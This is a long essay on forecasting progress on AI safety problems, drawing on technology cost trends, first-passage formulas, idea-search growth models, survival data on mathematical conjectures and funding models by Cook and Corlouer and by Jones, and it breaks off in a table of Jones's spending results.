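A forecast for solar panel costs can be checked against later data. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their cost had been falling about 10 percent a year. The model gave a 5 percent chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same parameters imply a central forecast of about 30 cents for 2023, with a two-in-three chance of a price between 15 and 62 cents. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual 2023 cost at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in 2013 dollars. It also reports that outcomes for renewable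 energy have typically fallen within the method's 95 percent forecast intervals.

Wind power shows how a trend can mislead. The cost of turbines has fallen about 4 percent a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Those other costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Someone who extended the trend in total cost would eventually predict $30, which wind never reaches in their forecast.

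### The chance of crossing a threshold

Farmer and Lafond also use their model to calculate the chance of passing a threshold. They imagine a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and, on average, gets no cheaper. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper than this rival after about 11 years. The threshold here is the price of a competing product, which anyone can look up.

Their calculation gives the chance that solar is cheaper in a particular year. If a problem stays solved once solved, the forecaster needs the chance that the index reaches the threshold at any time before the deadline. Statisticians call the time when a process first reaches a threshold a first hitting time, or first passage. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review uses of first hitting times in medicine, engineering and the social sciences. In one example, the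 gap between the positions of management and labour drifts downwards during a strike, and the strike ends when the gap first reaches zero.

For an index that rises by m a year on average, with yearly shocks of typical size s, the chance of covering a distance d within T years is

P = Φ((mT − d)/(s√T)) + exp(2md/s²)·Φ((−mT − d)/(s√T))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and m, s and d are in natural logarithms of the index. The first term is the chance that the index is above the threshold at the deadline. The second adds the chance that it crossed earlier and then fell back below.

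Suppose m is 0.35, which means a doubling about every two years, the pace of Moore's Law for chips. Let s be 0.15 and the deadline ten years away. On average the index rises by 3.5 in that time, a 33-fold improvement. If the threshold is exactly that far away, the chance of reaching it is 53 percent. If it is 20 percent nearer, at 2.8 (a 16-fold improvement), the chance is 94 percent. If it is 20 percent further, at 4.2 (a 67-fold improvement), the chance is 8 percent. Misjudging the required improvement by a factor of two is therefore enough to move the chance from 94 percent to about half, or from about half to 8 percent.

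Shocks of 0.15 are small for a trend this fast. The technologies that improved faster in Farmer and Lafond's study also had larger shocks, and their fitted line implies shocks of about 0.29 for a trend of 0.35. Laser diodes, with a trend of 0.36, had shocks of 0.29. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from a limited record and allow for carry-over between years. The table includes these corrections, using the carry-over value of 0.63. Its last two columns give the chance of being above the threshold in year ten, which is slightly lower than the chance of having crossed it by then.

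| Improvement needed | Trend known, shocks of 0.15 | Trend known, shocks of 0.29 | Trend estimated from 40 annual changes | Trend estimated from 5 annual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 94% | 82% | 69% | 62% |
| 33-fold | 53% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 67-fold | 8% | 26% | 31% | 38% |

With only five annual changes, the trend hardly distinguishes between these thresholds, and the formula is also less accurate for such short records. A long record is more useful when the threshold is very near or very far. With 40 annual changes, the chance of being above the threshold in year ten is about 98 percent for a twofold improvement and 1 percent for a thousandfold one.

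The trend contains no information about where the threshold lies. In medicine, researchers can study many patients who have already reached the endpoint. Lee and Whitmore warn that even then, it is hard to use survival times to estimate the distance and the drift separately, because the average time depends on their ratio. A patient who starts twice as far from the threshold and declines twice as fast takes the same time on average. For an unsolved problem, there are no crossings to study.

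The threshold may also move. If a tool for detecting sabotage has to keep up with increasingly capable saboteurs, m should be the growth of the index minus the growth of the threshold. If the threshold grows faster than the index, the tool can catch up only through favorable shocks, and the chance that it ever does is exp(−2d|m|/s²). Suppose the tool needs a 2.7-fold improvement today, so that d is 1, and the threshold's growth exceeds the index's by 0.05 a year. With shocks of 0.29, the tool has about a 30 percent chance of ever catching up.

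### Jumps and changes in effort

Research sometimes advances in one large step rather than the many small steps of a random walk. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the example of the chess program Stockfish, measuring its progress by how much less computing power it needed to play equally well. From 2013 its efficiency improved fairly steadily, with small fluctuations, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Anyone who had estimated the size of the shocks from earlier data would have considered such a jump extremely unlikely.

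Suppose we split the average trend in the example with shocks of 0.15 into two parts, a steady rise in the index of 0.275 a year and a 5 percent chance each year of a 4.5-fold jump. The chance of reaching the 67-fold threshold within ten years rises from 8 percent to about a quarter. The chance of reaching the 16-fold threshold falls from 94 percent to roughly 70 percent, because progress without a jump is slower than before. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their cost data, so jumps may matter less for manufactured products than for software.

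The formula also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Cost forecasters can choose between two rules. Under the generalised version of Moore's Law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's Law, also called the experience curve, the fall depends on cumulative production instead. Past data barely distinguish between them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two rules and found that their forecast errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Baumgärtner and Farmer explain that production has usually grown exponentially while costs fell exponentially, which makes the two rules equivalent.

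A yearly cost trend and Wright's Law, which ties cost to cumulative production, give different forecasts when growth in production slows. If the yearly trend continues, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. Under Wright's Law, with a plausible slowdown in installation, it would cost $12 to $15.

Safety forecasters have the same difficulty with research effort, because a trend measured while effort grew steadily is a poor guide to what a sudden increase in funding would achieve. Erdil and colleagues found that adding data on research inputs often does not significantly improve a growth model's fit to the output data, so even fields with good records may not show how extra effort affects progress.

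### Progress as a search for the best idea

The random walk describes how an index moves but doesn't explain why. The economist Samuel Kortum proposed an explanation in which researchers search for better ideas and use only the best one found so far. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) aims to explain why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), sets out the mechanism.

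Each new idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality, and it is a breakthrough only if it is better than every idea before it. The hundredth idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being a breakthrough, since each of the first hundred is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of breakthroughs after N ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.58, which is 7.5 after 1,000 ideas and 9.8 after 10,000. Research has to keep growing exponentially to produce breakthroughs at a constant rate.

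For productivity to grow exponentially as well, the average breakthrough must be a constant percentage improvement. Kortum proves that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea exceeds quality z is z^(−b), with quality measured in multiples of the lowest possible value. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives that the quality of the best of N ideas then grows in proportion to N^(1/b). The equation of Bloom and colleagues gives the same power law, with the same b. Each doubling of N therefore raises the logarithm of the best idea's quality by the same amount.

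The model also gives a success curve. Let p be the chance that a single idea exceeds the threshold. Then

P(success by N ideas) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With b = 3, the estimate for the American economy, and a threshold of 21.5, each idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 percent after 1,000 ideas, 18 percent after 2,000 and 63 percent after 10,000. The second thousand ideas add almost as much as the first. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, by contrast, an extra unit of effort adds half as much chance of success at 2,000 units as at 1,000. So in the same search, the logarithm of the index grows logarithmically, while the chance of success rises almost linearly at first.

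In the random walk, an index that has covered 90 percent of the distance to the threshold has only the last 10 percent to go. But in Kortum's model, even if the best idea so far is at 90 percent of the threshold, the next idea has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it as at the start. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the trend and still disagree about whether past progress has brought a solution any nearer. That depends on how far researchers can build on what they have already found. Kortum left such spillovers out to keep the model simple and did not claim they were unimportant.

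Growth in his model is also smooth only because he averages over a very large number of products, each of which improves in random jumps at random times. A single safety problem is more like one product than the average of all of them, so judging it by the small shocks in an economy-wide index would make its progress look more predictable than it is.

Jones shows that a different search process can produce the same steady growth. In his version, ideas are combinations of ingredients, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. The number of recipes rises so fast that growth no longer requires a Pareto distribution and can come from distributions such as the normal, in which exceptionally good ideas are much rarer.

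But the success curve is very different. Suppose one recipe in about a million exceeds the threshold. Then 17 ingredients give a 12 percent chance of success and 21 give 86 percent. If each ingredient takes the same amount of research, raising the chance that much takes 24 percent more research, compared with 16 times as much in Kortum's model.

Patent data might show which model is right, since Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas and the combinatorial model predicts a rising flow. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. Kortum saw little upward trend in patents, but he excluded inventions from abroad and acknowledged that including them would produce a clear rise. The evidence somewhat favours the combinatorial model, but it concerns whole economies and may not apply to a search for one solution.

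### An uncertain threshold brings back the logarithm

So far we have treated p as known, but a forecaster who doesn't know the threshold doesn't know p either. Suppose they consider six values equally likely: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, and so on down to 1 in 10 million. Averaging the six success curves gives the last column below.

| Ideas tried | Chance of success if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of success if p could be any of the six values |
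|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 46% |
| 100,000 | Over 99% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99% | 79% |

Each tenfold increase in effort now adds about 17 percentage points, or 5 per doubling, which is Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve.

Failure is also informative when p is uncertain. The first thousand ideas then have a 29 percent chance of success, but if they fail, the second thousand have only about an 8 percent chance, because the failure suggests that the threshold is high. If p were known to be 1 in 10,000, the second thousand would have the same 9.5 percent chance as the first, even after the first thousand failed.

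Growth data can help a forecaster judge whether their uncertainty is wide enough to justify this curve, because b determines how much more effort a higher threshold requires. At b = 3, the six values of p correspond to thresholds between 4.6 and 215, a 46-fold range. Few people could confidently place the threshold of an unsolved problem more precisely than that. At b = 0.2, the estimate for chips, the same uncertainty about effort would correspond to thresholds that differ by a factor of 10²⁵.

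The logarithmic curve is therefore a good approximation in a field that behaves like the American economy. But in a field that behaves like chips, spreading the chance of success evenly over twenty doublings would be a serious mistake, because most of it falls within a few doublings even if the forecaster is unsure of the threshold by a factor of a thousand.

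## The case for using records of solved problems instead

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs an index and a threshold, and many unsolved problems have neither. A record of how long earlier problems stayed open needs only the dates when each problem was posed and solved. Whether researchers will solve a safety problem before a deadline is a yes-or-no question, so some forecasters prefer yes-or-no data. Mathematics has the best records of this kind. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, and a proof or a counterexample settles it for good.

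### A half-life for conjectures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, built such a record of mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia. The group collected the conjectures in 2014, noted when mathematicians had posed and settled each one, and updated the list in 2020 (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made conjectures look quicker to solve than they are. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts an open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it from the calculation. Suppose mathematicians solved three of five conjectures after 20, 60 and 120 years, and the other two are still open at ages 40 and 90. At age 20, four of the five stay open, so the estimated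 share still open is 80 percent. Only three conjectures reach age 60 unsolved, and two of those stay open, so the estimate falls to two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent.

The resulting survival curve, which gives the share of conjectures still open at each age, is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. An exponential curve means that the hazard rate, the chance per year that mathematicians solve a problem that is still open, is the same at every age. Here it is

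h = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.6 percent a year

The chance of a solution within T years is 1 − e^(−hT), or about 6 percent for ten years, 11 percent for twenty and 26 percent for fifty. If a safety problem were like one of these conjectures and the deadline were ten years away, the forecast would be about 6 percent, and making it would not require measuring progress or effort.

Bergal lists several ways the sample could mislead. People may remember old conjectures because they were solved and forget those that weren't, which would make the estimated hazard rate too high. They may also remember conjectures for being unusually hard, which would make the estimate too low for ordinary problems. There is little data on conjectures that stayed open for a very long time, so that end of the curve is the least reliable.

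### The growing number of mathematicians

An earlier forecast shows how much the handling of unsolved problems matters. In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. They looked at how long 18 solved problems had taken and put the chance of an answer by 2024 at about 50 percent. They included no unsolved problems, as a reader soon pointed out.

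Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them and 84 were still open, so a sample of solved problems alone would have left out more than half. Their best simple model has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, which gives a conjecture a 9.5 percent chance of being settled within ten years. That rate is well above Bergal's and corresponds to an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years.

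They doubted that any such rate was meaningful, because mathematics had changed too much over the period. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, tripling every 55 years. This was close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. Most conjectures on record are therefore too young to have waited a century, so long waits would be rare in the data even if most conjectures took centuries to solve.

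Once Hisano and Sornette removed waits of under 20 years, where they thought the list was least complete, both the solved and the open conjectures followed the curve that this growth alone would produce, apart from a few very long waits. They then simulated four distributions of solution times, which all fitted about equally well, and chose the constant rate because it was the simplest. They published the work in 2014 under a more cautious title, *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*.

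Bergal's estimator avoids part of this difficulty because it compares each conjecture only with others that have reached the same age. But it can't separate the effect of a conjecture's age from the effect of the profession's growth. The hazard rate should fall as conjectures age, since mathematicians solve the easier ones first, and rise as more mathematicians join the profession. These two effects could cancel out and produce a constant rate.

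Hisano and Sornette also forecast a 41 percent chance of an answer to P versus NP by 2024. They say that the forecast allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1 percent a year gives the same 41 percent over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. The problem was still unsolved in 2012, and the same constant rate gives only an 11 percent chance of an answer in the 12 years from then to 2024.

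The year 2024 passed without an answer. An 11 percent forecast gave that outcome an 89 percent chance and a 50 percent forecast gave it a 50 percent chance, so the result favours the lower forecast by less than two to one. We can't learn much from one problem about which method is better.

### Whether old problems are less likely to fall

If the hazard rate is constant, a conjecture's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will stay open. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) contrasts this with another argument. If someone comes across a problem at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 75 percent chance that at least a quarter of that lifetime remains, which means the problem will last at least a third as long again as it already has. A 300-year-old conjecture would then have a 75 percent chance of lasting another century, compared with 37 percent under a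 constant rate of 1 percent a year. The paper presents this conflict as unresolved, and notes that the constant rate is supported by data while the other argument is generic.

Laplace's rule of succession is a similar way to reason from age. If something has not happened in n years, the rule puts its chance of happening next year at 1/(n + 2). That is 4.5 percent for a conjecture that has been open for 20 years and 0.5 percent for one open for 200. The answer depends somewhat on the unit of time. Epoch AI's *A time invariant version of Laplace's rule* gives the example of a city that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a two-in-three chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52 percent. The unit matters less for old conjectures. Switching from years to months raises the 20-year-old conjecture's chance only from 4.5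 to about 4.7 percent.

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere lists 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022 and uses the rule to predict how many of them mathematicians will solve. The 90 percent ranges are 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. Bergal's half-life implies about 4, 6 and 12 solutions, all below Sempere's ranges, because Laplace's rule gives a higher yearly chance to any conjecture less than about 167 years old. The test could therefore help to choose between the two models.

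The three-year count was due in late 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published it. The later counts will be harder to interpret. Sempere's ranges treat the conjectures as independent, but one reader objected that their chances of being solved are correlated, so the experiment is more like a single draw than 206 separate ones. This objection is much stronger now that AI has solved many old problems within a few months.

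### From years to effort

The hazard rate so far has been per year, but estimating the value of extra research requires a rate per unit of effort. Kwa used the conjecture data to support his view that tractability varies little between problems. He reasoned that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, so the returns to effort must be roughly logarithmic.

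We can check this by eliminating time, as with life expectancy. If cumulative effort E grows at rate g from a starting value E₀, the formula 1 − e^(−hT) becomes

share solved = 1 − (E/E₀)^(−h/g)

This is Cotton-Barratt's Pareto distribution, with α equal to h/g. Each doubling of cumulative effort solves the same fraction of the problems that are still open. With h at 0.0059 and g at 2 percent, α is about 0.3, and successive doublings solve 19, 15, 12, 10 and 8 percent of the original problems. If the share solved grew logarithmically, it would rise by about 20.5 percentage points with each doubling and pass 100 percent on the fifth. Kwa's inference is therefore a good approximation only while the share solved is small.

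The result also depends heavily on g. If mathematical effort grew by 5 percent a year instead of 2, each doubling would solve only 8 percent of the open problems. We also have to decide which effort to count, which is difficult. E₀ is the total effort when someone posed the conjecture, so it includes the whole field's earlier work. Effort on the conjecture itself starts at zero, and if we count only that, the returns are nearly linear at first and approach the formula only after several decades.

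A more serious objection is that the formula assumes effort causes the solutions. The same survival curve would appear if conjectures were solved at a fixed rate however much effort mathematicians made, for example because solutions depended on rare insights that don't come sooner when more people work. It would also appear if the hazard rate were proportional to the effort on each conjecture and that effort had stayed level. Effort per conjecture may have stayed level, since Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the population.

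These three explanations fit the past equally well, but they imply different outcomes if effort suddenly increased. The table shows the chance of solving an open conjecture within ten years, using Bergal's hazard rate and assuming that effort had been growing by 2 percent a year.

| Annual effort compared with the old trend | Effort has no effect | Each doubling of cumulative effort solves 19% of open problems | Hazard rate is proportional to annual effort |
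|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 times | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 times | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| 100 times | 6% | 61% | Over 99% |

Historical records could not show which column is right because they contain no sudden hundredfold increase in effort on a fixed set of conjectures. AI may have caused such an increase in 2026.

### The run of solutions in 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, the company released hundreds of results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

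The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

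Several more famous problems were solved in November. On the 20th, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The next day OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a question that dates from the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) describes that result in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

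P versus NP was still open at the end of November. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that an AI company has an unpublished answer, but nobody has released one.

A list of famous solutions, such as the 18 problems in *New Scientist*, is a biased sample. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, which makes a fairer comparison possible. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, with the results organised into 372 groups. If each group settles at least one problem, the model solved at least 9 percent of the problems within six weeks of the start of its training. At Bergal's hazard rate, mathematicians would take more than 16 years to solve that share. Many of the 4,000 problems are probably easier or less studied than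 the conjectures on Wikipedia, so the true acceleration may be less than this comparison implies, though it is still unlikely to be small.

One reading is that the historical hazard rate no longer applies, because it describes research done by people and there is now a new kind of researcher. Forecasts that did not rely on the rate also failed. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it was still 10 to 20 years away. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao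 had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The other reading is that the rate per year rose because effort rose, while the rate per doubling of cumulative effort stayed about the same. At 19 percent per doubling, cumulative effort has to rise by only about 40 percent to solve 9 percent of the open problems. A tenfold rise would solve about half of them. If AI systems did the equivalent of decades of mathematical work in a few weeks, the formula predicts a sudden run of solutions.

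It is hard to say whether they did. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. For the second reading to be right, those three hours would have to equal about 40 percent of all the work people had done on a typical problem in the set. That is plausible for an obscure question that a few people had tried for a month, but much less plausible for a problem to which specialists had devoted their careers. The proofs of the best-known problems may, however, have taken far more compute than the average.

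A defender of the second reading could reply that an hour of this model's work is equivalent to thousands of hours of a mathematician's. But that argument is circular if the only evidence for the ratio is the number of problems the model solved, because any run of solutions would fit a constant rate per doubling if the ratio were chosen to suit.

Measuring AI effort directly would be a better test. OpenAI could give the model twice as much computing power on the roughly 3,600 problems it did not solve, then twice as much again, and count the solutions each time. If the model solved a similar share of the remaining problems with each doubling of total computing power, that would support the logarithmic account in a way the historical records can't. If the share fell quickly towards zero, the first run had probably solved the problems the model could solve, and the rest would need new ideas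 or a better model.

P versus NP may need new ideas. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project in which 117 AI agents produced 457 computer-checked intermediate results in about twenty hours. Maier argues that none of this shows an answer is closer, because three proven barriers rule out whole families of techniques. In Wu's terms, those families are flawed approaches. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP appear to get round one of the barriers. Aaronson attributes this to their use of diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field.

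The Riemann hypothesis is also weaker evidence for a break than it looks. At Bergal's rate, a conjecture has a 37 percent chance of staying unsolved for 167 years, as this one did, so a solution at that age is unremarkable. Williams also reports that mathematicians are checking a rival 900-page draft proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, people were about to solve the problem anyway. The number of problems solved at once is stronger evidence.

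### How far a safety problem resembles a conjecture

Mathematicians can agree very quickly that someone has proved a conjecture, even when nobody understands the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers certified it within about a day. They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the right statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard mathematical library. That step is essential because, as Gasarch warns, a computer may correctly verify a theorem other than the one people intended.

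Some safety problems can be stated as precisely as a mathematical conjecture, such as whether a given training method guarantees a given property under stated assumptions. Bergal suggests that solution times in mathematics are informative to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI are similar, so they could be informative for these problems. The solutions of 2026 would then be a reason to expect faster progress than the historical 6 percent per decade. But many safety problems have no agreed test of success. Turning the worry into a statement that someone could prove may be most of the work, and the conjecture data leave that work out because they start when a conjecture is stated.

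Mathematicians usually pose a conjecture when they understand a subject well enough to guess the answer, but a safety problem gets attention because of the harm it could cause, even if researchers lack the concepts to make progress on it. This would make safety problems slower to solve, on average, than conjectures of the same age.

Finally, the records count a conjecture as solved whether it was proved or disproved. A proof that no method could make a certain kind of AI safe would also settle the question, and it might persuade people not to build that kind of AI, but it would not give developers a way to build it safely. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that no such method exists, and that proving this would be as hard as finding a method, the 6 percent chance of an answer within ten years becomes a 4 percent chance of a method that works.

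## The case for setting the success curve by judgement

Someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety this year needs to estimate what the money would achieve, even without a trend to extend or a record of similar problems. Some modellers therefore choose a success curve, a formula that links effort to the chance of success or to the remaining risk, and set its numbers by judgement.

The argument for setting the success curve by judgement is that a funder can't avoid making one. Anyone who spends 2 percent of their money each year is already acting as if some success curve were true, usually without having written it down. With an explicit guess, a funder can at least vary the curve and see whether the decision changes.

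### A curve based on preparedness

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers. The funder wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, turns out well. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save.

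The stock of research, R, changes according to

dR/dt = x^η·R^α + λR

Here x is annual spending on research, and η determines how quickly returns diminish as spending rises within a year. If α is positive, existing research makes new research cheaper, and if it is negative, more expensive. The last term allows old research to lose its relevance. Influence follows a similar equation, except that it also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The model then combines research and influence into one number, preparedness, written S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

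Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Success is as likely as failure when preparedness equals S₀, and l sets the curve's steepness. Preparedness is the output index, and the curve represents a belief that success requires it to reach a threshold, most likely near S₀.

Users set the curve by choosing its steepness and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. Cook's own guesses were 0.15 and 10 percent. At that steepness, each unit of preparedness multiplies the odds of success by 1.16, so it takes about 15 more units to raise the chance from 10 to 50 percent, and another 15 to reach 90 percent. The units are "semi-arbitrary", so nobody could check those 15 units against data. In the easy, medium and hard versions of the problem that Cook and Corlouer compare, a 50 percent chance is about 5, 22 and 64 units away, respectively.

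The model has around 40 such settings. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse the values. For η he chose 0.3, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, the funder must spend ten times as much in a year to produce twice as much research. At 0.6 it takes about three times as much, and at 0.1 about a thousand times. Cook suggests estimating η from citations or readers' ratings on an online forum for alignment research.

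Growth studies could have helped to set α. If η is 1 and old research keeps its value, the research equation is the one that Bloom and colleagues proposed, with α equal to 1 − b. Cook's best guess of zero for α means that b is 1, so research gets neither easier nor harder in absolute terms. His 90 percent range for α, from −1.5 to 1, puts b between 0 and 2.5. That range includes the estimate for chips, 0.2, but not the estimate for the American economy, about 3. S₀ and l would still have to be set by judgement even if b were known exactly.

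### What the preparedness model recommends

Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital a year, depending on the scenario. They put actual spending at 3 percent or less.

The shape of the success curve strongly affects this advice. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030, average spending this decade rises from about 25 percent a year for the easy version of the problem to 35 percent for the hard one. If the even-chance date is 2040, average spending falls from about 18 percent for the easy version to 8 percent for the hard one. A funder on the flat lower part of an S-shaped curve gains little until they reach the steep part. If they have enough time, they can save until they can afford to get there, but otherwise they have to spend quickly. A logarithmic curve would give less reason to save for this purpose, because the first units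 of effort add the most.

We can see the S-shape in what happens when the funder starts with more or less money.

| Starting money, compared with the original estimate | Expected success | Average gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 times | 0.04 | |
| 0.1 times | 0.09 | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 times | 0.22 | 5.5 points |
| 1 times | 0.32 | 9.8 points |
| 10 times | 0.67 | 10.6 points |

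Logarithmic returns would make every figure in the last column the same. Here a doubling adds almost nothing for a very poor funder and about 10 points for one with at least half of the estimated money. Someone who looked only at the last two rows could mistake the model for a logarithmic one. (These figures average over possible arrival dates, discount later successes by 2 percent a year, and assume that the funder plans optimally for each budget, so they aren't the success curve itself.)

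The table also shows why explicit guesses are useful. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the movement had $32.3 billion and assigned at least $4 billion of it to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the total, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. A reader could then look up the row for half the money and see expected success fall from 0.32 to 0.22.

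However, these numbers apply only to worlds in which people's actions can affect how AGI goes. Cook and Corlouer ask users to set aside worlds in which AGI is certain to go well or certain to go badly whatever anyone does. Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to the first kind of world and 20 percent to the second. The model then applies to the remaining 50 percent, so a result of 0.32 adds 16 percentage points to the 30, for an overall chance of 46 percent that AGI goes well. A forecaster needs these shares to calculate the overall chance, but a funder can find the best spending plan without them, as long as some chance of making a difference remains, because changing the shares raises or lowers the value of every plan in the same way.

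Uncertainty about the settings is harder to deal with. In a later extension, Cook gave nearly all of them a range of values and looked for the fixed rate of spending that did best on average. The best rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, near the bottom of the original range. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the extension also let the funder spend after a warning that AGI was imminent, and Cook described the extension as preliminary. But the result suggests that the highest recommendations depend on particular combinations of guesses.

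With so many settings, some results are also hard to explain. In the model, the optimal spending is faster if research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, and also if it becomes more expensive. Cook and Corlouer found the result for more expensive research surprising and left it for later work.

A few results even depend on the unit used to measure money. Cook sets η for research at 0.3 in normal times and 0.05 after a warning that AGI is close. Ignoring the effect of existing research, $100 million a year buys about a third as much new research after the warning as before it if spending is measured in millions of dollars, but nearly twice as much if it is measured in billions. The main results avoid this problem because they assume no spending after a warning, but it does affect the estimate that a six-month warning would raise expected success by 36 percent.

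### Risk that falls a little with each dollar

Both the logistic curve and the thresholds in earlier sections treat safety as a problem that researchers either solve or fail to solve. Safety work may instead consist of many partial measures that each make a catastrophe somewhat less likely, in which case there is no threshold to estimate.

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the growth study by Bloom and colleagues, uses a model of this kind. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a one-off risk that AI causes human extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. If each person spends x on prevention during the period, the risk is

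d(x) = (1 − f)·d₀ + f·d₀·e^(−aNx)

In this formula, d₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and f is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The first term is therefore the risk that would remain however much people spent. N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending, and a is the effectiveness of that spending.

Few people could guess the parameter *a* directly. Jones asks instead what share of the removable risk a country would eliminate if it spent a whole year's GDP on prevention. His baseline answer is half. Another year's GDP would then remove half of what was left, and so on. A country that spent 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years would have spent one year's GDP in total.

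The benefits are calculated from the value that American agencies place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the initial risk is 1 percent and half of it can be removed, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Removable risk eliminated | Risk that remains |
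|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
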